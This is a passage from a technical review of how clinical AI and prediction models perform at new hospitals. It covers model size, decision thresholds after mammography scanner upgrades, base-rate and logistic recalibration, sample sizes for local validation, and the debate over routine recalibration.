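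In Askari and Golnari's experiments, a larger classifier on RAD-DINO features did no better than a linear one on new CheXpert patients (0.766 against 0.772). But its scores could be used to identify which patients had been in the training data much more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.694. The extra capacity went into memorising patients, with no visible effect on the average test score. The larger classifier may have gained nothing because Askari and Golnari trained on far fewer images than Gupta and colleagues did.

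Rafferty and Rajan tested networks of different sizes at outside hospitals, training each network on one of four collections and testing it on all four. The table shows the change in AUROC from the smaller network to the larger one within each of two families.

| Training collection | ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, home | Three outside collections | ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-B, home | Three outside collections |
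|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | −0.012 | +0.068, +0.090, +0.290 | +0.009 | −0.013, +0.003, −0.001 |
| MIMIC-CXR | −0.001 | −0.018, −0.006, +0.019 | −0.093 | +0.031, +0.033, +0.144 |
| NIH | −0.001 | −0.028, −0.158, +0.013 | −0.012 | +0.033, −0.001, +0.126 |
| PadChest | +0.002 | −0.041, −0.119, −0.013 | +0.001 | 0.000, −0.021, 0.000 |

The larger network did better in 11 of the 24 outside tests and worse in 11. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a difference of 0.290 between two similar networks suggests runs vary a lot. Rafferty and Rajan broke results down by age and sex for only one network, so their study can't show whether size affected some groups more than others.

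Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, compared full and heavily pruned networks case by case. Pruning shrinks a trained network by removing connections. Radiologists reviewed the radiographs on which the full and pruned networks disagreed, and judged them to have more label errors, poorer image quality and harder diagnoses than other radiographs. As in Zhong and colleagues' study, wrong labels may explain some of the cases that seem to favour one size, so doctors should check the labels of the 45 and the 25. However, a pruned network starts from the large network's weights, so it may behave differently from a small network trained from scratch.

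Lotfinia and colleagues' nine networks include small, medium and large versions of one design, DINOv3. In all three, AUROC did not differ significantly by race at either hospital, but false-positive rate did for at least 12 of the 13 findings. The study compared groups within each model but did not compare the model sizes with each other. Someone could compare the sizes using the same three networks, by training the classifiers only on Boston patients and comparing their results case by case in each group at Stanford.

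## Moving the decision threshold at a new hospital

Between 2016 and 2019, the breast-screening service in north-east Scotland took mammograms of about 56,000 women. Researchers later used the mammograms to test Mia, a commercial AI system that scores each woman's images from 0 to 1. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at the threshold its maker had fixed in advance, 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of them for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

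### One threshold for each version of the scanner software

The scanners are a likelier cause of the extra recalls than a difference in how common cancer was. Mia's maker had never evaluated it on this model of scanner, though its training images included some from the same manufacturer. A difference in how common cancer was can't explain the increase, because screening found cancer in only 0.8% of the women. Nearly all the extra recalls were therefore of women without it, and doubling the number of cancers would have raised the recall rate by less than one percentage point.

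The maker used a separate set of 16,204 local screens to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers plotted monthly recall rates at that threshold, they saw a sudden jump on four of the five scanners, at different dates. According to the image files, each jump coincided with a software upgrade on that scanner. Monthly recall was 8% to 13% before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it, while the human readers' recall rate hardly changed. The maker therefore set two thresholds, 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. The table gives results for 45,444 screens that were not used to set these thresholds.

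| | Cancers flagged, of 303 | Other women flagged, of 45,141 | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 298 | 21,631 | 48.3% |
| Mia, two local thresholds | 277 | 5,619 | 13.0% |
| First human reader | 261 | 2,185 | 5.4% |

The new thresholds cut unnecessary recalls by about 16,000 but missed 21 more cancers. The recall rate was still above the 9% that the UK programme accepts, and a stricter threshold would have missed even more cancers.

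Google's mammography system had similar trouble in London, as *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports. The team set its thresholds on images from around 2016, then ran it alongside the usual readers at 12 sites in the winter of 2023–24, without affecting anyone's care. In roughly the first two weeks, it recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the team changed the thresholds, its rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The team aimed to keep them within two percentage points of the first reader's, but the second service still missed that target by more than three points.

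The system ranked individual breasts equally well on the old and new images, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both. Newer scanners probably contributed to the problem. In the older images, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the scanner model used in Scotland and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Such problems are easy to miss because, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, most studies test an algorithm at one site on one manufacturer's device.

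### When only the base rate changes

If a new hospital differs only in how common the disease is, an exact correction exists, and it needs no individual outcomes from that hospital. It is simplest in odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule then becomes

odds of disease, given the inputs = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how much more often such inputs occur in patients with the disease than in patients without it. When only the base rate changes, the likelihood ratio stays the same, so

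new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose 20% of patients have the disease at the home hospital and 5% at the new one. The prior odds fall from 1/4 to 1/19, which multiplies every patient's odds by 4/19, or about 0.21. A patient with a score of 0.50 has odds of 1 at home and 0.21 at the new hospital, a probability of about 0.17.

| Score from the home model | True risk at the new hospital |
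|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 |

Whether the threshold should move depends on the hospital's goal. If doctors treat anyone who is more likely than not to have the disease, the threshold on the uncorrected score should rise from 0.50 to 0.83. If they want to catch a fixed share of cases, they can keep the old threshold, because a change in base rate alone doesn't change sensitivity or specificity. However, fewer of the flagged patients will have the disease. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the share falls from two thirds at the home hospital to 30% at the new one.

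The correction assumes that the model was well calibrated at the original hospital and that patients with the disease look the same at both hospitals. If the new hospital has fewer cases because it sees people at an earlier stage, the second assumption fails and the corrected probabilities will also be wrong.

### Intercept and slope

A more general correction estimates the adjustment from local outcomes. It uses the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

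logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the model's original probability and p′ is the corrected one. A statistician finds the intercept a and the slope b by fitting a logistic regression to local patients, with logit(p) as its only input. Multiplying the odds by 4/19 adds −1.56 to the logit, so the base-rate correction above has a = −1.56 and b = 1. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* compares the two usual versions, one that changes only the intercept and one that changes both.

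| Original probability | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 15% |
| 30% | 54% | 38% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 79% |

With a slope of 1, a positive intercept means the model underestimates everyone's risk. A slope below 1 means its predictions are too extreme, so the high ones need lowering and the low ones need raising.

Overfitting is a common cause of a low slope, because a model that has fitted noise makes predictions that are too extreme for new patients. So changing only the intercept will usually not be enough for a model developed on a small sample, according to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*. A large network trained on few patients carries the same risk, although the larger pretrained image networks that Naganuma and colleagues tested were mostly less overconfident on unseen sources than the smaller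 ones.

Recalibration leaves AUROC unchanged whenever b is positive. In that case a + b · logit(p) rises with p, and so does p′. Patients therefore stay in the same order, and AUROC depends only on that order. If b were negative, the order would reverse and an AUROC of 0.40 would become 0.60. A negative b means that the model ranks local patients backwards, which needs explaining before anyone uses the corrected scores.

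This holds only if everyone gets the same formula. In Scotland, a healthy woman scanned after the upgrade could score higher than a woman with cancer scanned before it. Separate corrections for the two software versions can put that pair in the right order, whereas no single correction can. (The chest radiograph models whose false-positive rates differed between racial groups had a similar problem, with one threshold for groups whose scores were distributed differently.)

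### A larger model that loses only at the old threshold

A comparison of model sizes can go wrong for the same reason. The small and large kidney-injury networks from the first section had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82 at the hospital abroad. At the home hospital, the team had set each network's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the patients who didn't develop the injury.

Suppose the large network also uses the number of blood tests a patient has had, and the hospital abroad orders fewer tests for everyone. This lowers all the large network's scores there by 0.8 standard deviations. The small network doesn't use the number of tests, so its scores for healthy patients are distributed as before. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the results for 1,000 patients who develop the injury and 9,000 who don't are as follows.

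| | Cases caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, home threshold | 464 | 900 | 68.2% | 0.80 |
| Large network, home threshold | 216 | 168 | 59.8% | 0.82 |
| Small network, threshold reset | 464 | 900 | 68.2% | 0.80 |
| Large network, threshold reset | 505 | 900 | 70.3% | 0.82 |

With the thresholds set at the original hospital, the large network misses more than three quarters of the cases and appears much worse than the small one. The new hospital then resets both thresholds to flag 10% of healthy patients, which leaves the small network's threshold unchanged. The large network now catches 41 more cases than the small one, with the same number of false alarms.

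The apparent reversal in the models' ranking comes entirely from the decision threshold. The large network does rely on a practice at the home hospital, but here the change in practice lowers every score equally, so the order of the cases stays the same. Studies that report only accuracy can't rule out this threshold effect. One of them is the Camelyon17 experiment in which a smaller diffusion model did better than a larger one on slides from an unseen hospital.

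### Aortic repair and bypass surgery

Two models that predict which patients will have a long stay after an operation both lost accuracy at new hospitals, but for different reasons. In *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) predict stays of more than 12 days after repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm from inside the vessel. They developed the model at one hospital in Guangxi, China, and tested it at another. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) predict stays of more than three days in intensive care after coronary bypass surgery. They trained boosted trees on patients from Boston (MIMIC-IV) and tested them on patients from eICU, a database that covers many US hospitals.

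| | Aortic repair | Bypass surgery |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at home | 0.971 | 0.774 |
| AUROC at the new hospitals | 0.958 | 0.645 |
| Long stays at home | 20.5% | 29.7% |
| Long stays at the new hospitals | 35.3% | 29.7% |
| Intercept | 1.633 | −0.341 |
| Slope | 0.859 | 0.634 |
| True risk of a patient given 30% | about 70% | about 29% |

#### The model with a large intercept

The aortic model ranked patients at the second hospital almost as well as at the first, but its probabilities were far too low. At a threshold of 0.30, sensitivity fell from 91.2% to 73.2% and specificity rose from 93.7% to 97.3%, as one would expect if scores fell and the threshold stayed the same. At the second hospital, the model missed 22 of the 82 long stays and raised four false alarms.

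An intercept of 1.633 multiplies the odds by about 5.1. The odds of a long stay were only 2.1 times as high at the second hospital as at the first, so the difference in base rate accounts for less than half of the correction on the logit scale. Patients with similar model inputs probably stayed longer at the second hospital. Hu and colleagues suggest differences in care and discharge policy as the reason, and the 12-day limit used to define a long stay would magnify their effect. The median stay was 11 days at the first hospital and 12 at the second, so discharging patients a day later would push many of them past the limit.

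Adding a constant to every logit can correct this kind of error. The slope's confidence interval, from 0.63 to 1.09, includes 1, so there is no clear evidence that the predictions were too extreme. A score between 0.05 and 0.08 at the second hospital corresponds to the same risk as a score of 0.30 at the first. Because the model ranks patients so well, a threshold in that range should catch most of the missed patients without many false alarms.

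The study also compares a smaller model with a larger one. A logistic regression on five clinical measurements had an AUROC of 0.917 at the first hospital and 0.944 at the second. Adding two features from a 200-layer network that reads CT scans raised these figures to 0.971 and 0.958. The larger model's lead shrank from 0.054 to 0.014, and its lead at the second hospital was not statistically significant (P = 0.059). Overfitting may explain part of the drop, because the network had trained on most of the patients used to test it at the first hospital.

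#### The model that lost its ranking

The base rate was the same in both bypass cohorts, and the average predicted risk was only about 5% too high. But the calibration slope was below 1, meaning the predictions were too extreme. Patients with a predicted risk of 90% had a true risk of about 74%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% had a true risk of about 10%.

Liu and colleagues recalibrated the model and brought the calibration slope to 0.998. The AUROC stayed at 0.645, so in more than a third of pairs of one long-stay and one short-stay patient, the model still gave the short-stay patient the higher risk. Recalibration also barely moves the threshold, because a corrected risk of 0.30 corresponds to an original score of 0.31. At a threshold of 0.30, the model flagged 41% of patients and caught 55% of the long stays, compared with the 41% that flagging the same number at random would catch.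 A lower threshold would catch more long stays but also flag more patients who leave on time.

Better ranking requires changing how the model uses its inputs, or using different inputs. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises that researchers may have to re-estimate the effects of predictors when these differ between populations. Liu and colleagues' comparison suggests that local fitting would help. A logistic regression fitted to the eICU patients, using mainly data from before the operation, reached 0.659 under cross-validation, slightly above the transferred model, which also had data from the first day in intensive care.

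Some of the fall in AUROC may also come from pooling patients across hospitals. The eICU patients came from many hospitals, and if some discharge patients later than others, a patient at one hospital can stay longer than a sicker patient at another. Calculating AUROC within each hospital would show how much of the fall this explains, and a separate intercept for each hospital could correct that part.

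Complexity did not cause the loss of ranking. Liu and colleagues also released a logistic regression fitted to the same kind of data, and its score fell too, from 0.736 in Boston to 0.623 on eICU. The boosted trees scored higher in both places, though by less on the new patients.

### Choosing the threshold on separate local cases

A hospital that resets a threshold needs one set of local patients to choose it and another to check it. *Construction and Validation of a TyG-ALT-Based Diagnostic Risk-Stratification Model* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with adjusting and checking a model on the same patients. The model estimates the chance of fatty liver disease in people with sleep apnoea. On 116 patients from a second hospital, it had a calibration intercept of −0.338 and a slope of 1.448. After it was recalibrated on those patients, its intercept and slope on the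 same patients were 0.000 and 1.000.

Those two numbers are uninformative because logistic recalibration always produces them on the data used to fit it, even if the model ranks patients backwards. The threshold of 0.564 was also chosen on these patients, to give the best combination of sensitivity and specificity, so both are likely to be lower in the next 116 patients. In the bypass study, by contrast, Liu and colleagues used cross-validation, so the formula for each patient was fitted on other patients.

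The number of patients needed depends mostly on how rare the outcome is. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give this formula for measuring sensitivity:

N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × base rate)

SE is the standard error the hospital is willing to accept. They suggest a 95% confidence interval no more than 10 percentage points wide, which means an SE of 0.0255. The table applies the formula to three base rates, the last from the Scottish screening data.

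| Base rate | Patients needed if sensitivity is 90% | Patients needed if sensitivity is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 692 | 1,230 |
| 5% | 2,766 | 4,918 |
| 0.8% | 17,288 | 30,733 |

In each row, the first figure amounts to about 138 patients with the disease and the second to about 246.

Estimating the slope takes more patients. In simulations of a model for blood clots in the leg, *External validation of clinical prediction models* finds that the confidence interval for the slope is 0.46 wide on average with 100 patients who have the outcome, and 0.33 wide with 200. With 100, a true slope of 1 could easily be estimated as 0.8. The interval for AUROC was only 0.09 wide with the same 100 patients, so a hospital can often confirm that the model's ranking of patients still holds before it can estimate the slope with much precision.

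Hu and colleagues plan to adjust the intercept of the aortic model at each new hospital using 50 to 100 patients, which is probably too few. With 232 patients, the 95% interval for their intercept was 1.633 ± 0.73. The margin would be about ± 1.1 with 100 similar patients and about ± 1.6 with 50, which is nearly as large as the correction.

A threshold that fixes the false-positive rate is much easier to set, because it requires data only from people without the disease. With 1,000 of them, a hospital can set a specificity of 90% to within about two percentage points. Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate, which requires no outcome data and was available within weeks. When fewer than 1% of people have cancer, the recall rate is a good proxy for the false-positive rate. But it is little help in estimating missed cancers, and the whole live study included only 73 cancers found at screening.

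### The objection to routine recalibration

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue against adjusting a model before asking why its probabilities are wrong. In their example, Hospital A develops a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it. The model was miscalibrated at B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. If most hospitals grade as A does, the original model is better for nearly everyone, and publishing B's version as an improvement does harm. If B is about to adopt A's grading method, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong even at B.

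They also collect real cases in which researchers found the cause. In one, family history had a weaker effect in a prostate cancer model than in ordinary clinical records, because the model came from a screening trial that asked every man about his relatives. Clinics tend to note a relative's cancer only when it was serious, so a recorded family history is a stronger sign of risk there. Anyone who knows this can predict which other hospitals will have the same problem, whereas a new intercept from one clinic helps only that clinic. In another case, two dementia models still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers refitted the intercept, because the effects of body weight and cholesterol change with age and the new patients were older.

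The Scottish study supports the objection. The first local threshold came from a routine recalibration, which fitted a single number to a mixture of images from before and after the upgrade. The researchers found the cause because they plotted the results by month and by machine, and knowing the cause led them to a different remedy.

Recalibration can also make a weak model look sound in print. The bypass model had a calibration slope of 0.634 at the outside hospitals, but that figure appears only in the body of the paper. The abstract gives slopes of 0.973 for Boston and 0.998 for the outside hospitals, and the second figure is the slope after recalibration. Hu and colleagues chose not to recalibrate their aortic model on the second hospital's data, partly because they wanted the external test to show how the original model performed. They also thought a correction fitted to the second hospital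 might not suit a third.

Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, compared cohorts from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. The patients had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The more two cohorts differed, the worse a model developed in one tended to be calibrated in the other, with rank correlations of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. The comparisons reuse the same few cohorts, so they are less conclusive than their P values imply, but they give little reason to expect a correction made at one hospital to work at another.

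Still, a service may have to act before an investigation is finished. If Google's system had been making real decisions in London, a service that waited for a full explanation would have recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader did. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that recalibration is often the right remedy and that a partial understanding of the cause can be enough to choose a remedy. They also point out that it would be impractical to test a sepsis model separately at each of the roughly 5,000 US hospitals with an intensive care unit, many of which have fewer than five beds.

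A hospital can reasonably start by measuring AUROC, intercept and slope on the unchanged model, then break the errors down by date, device and ward. A sudden jump on one machine suggests an equipment problem, while a steady offset across the hospital suggests a difference in its policies or patients. If the model still ranks cases as well as before, the hospital can use a new threshold in the meantime. Kelly and colleagues expect threshold changes to be enough for moderate drift, but think that a large change in how scanners produce images may require retraining the model.
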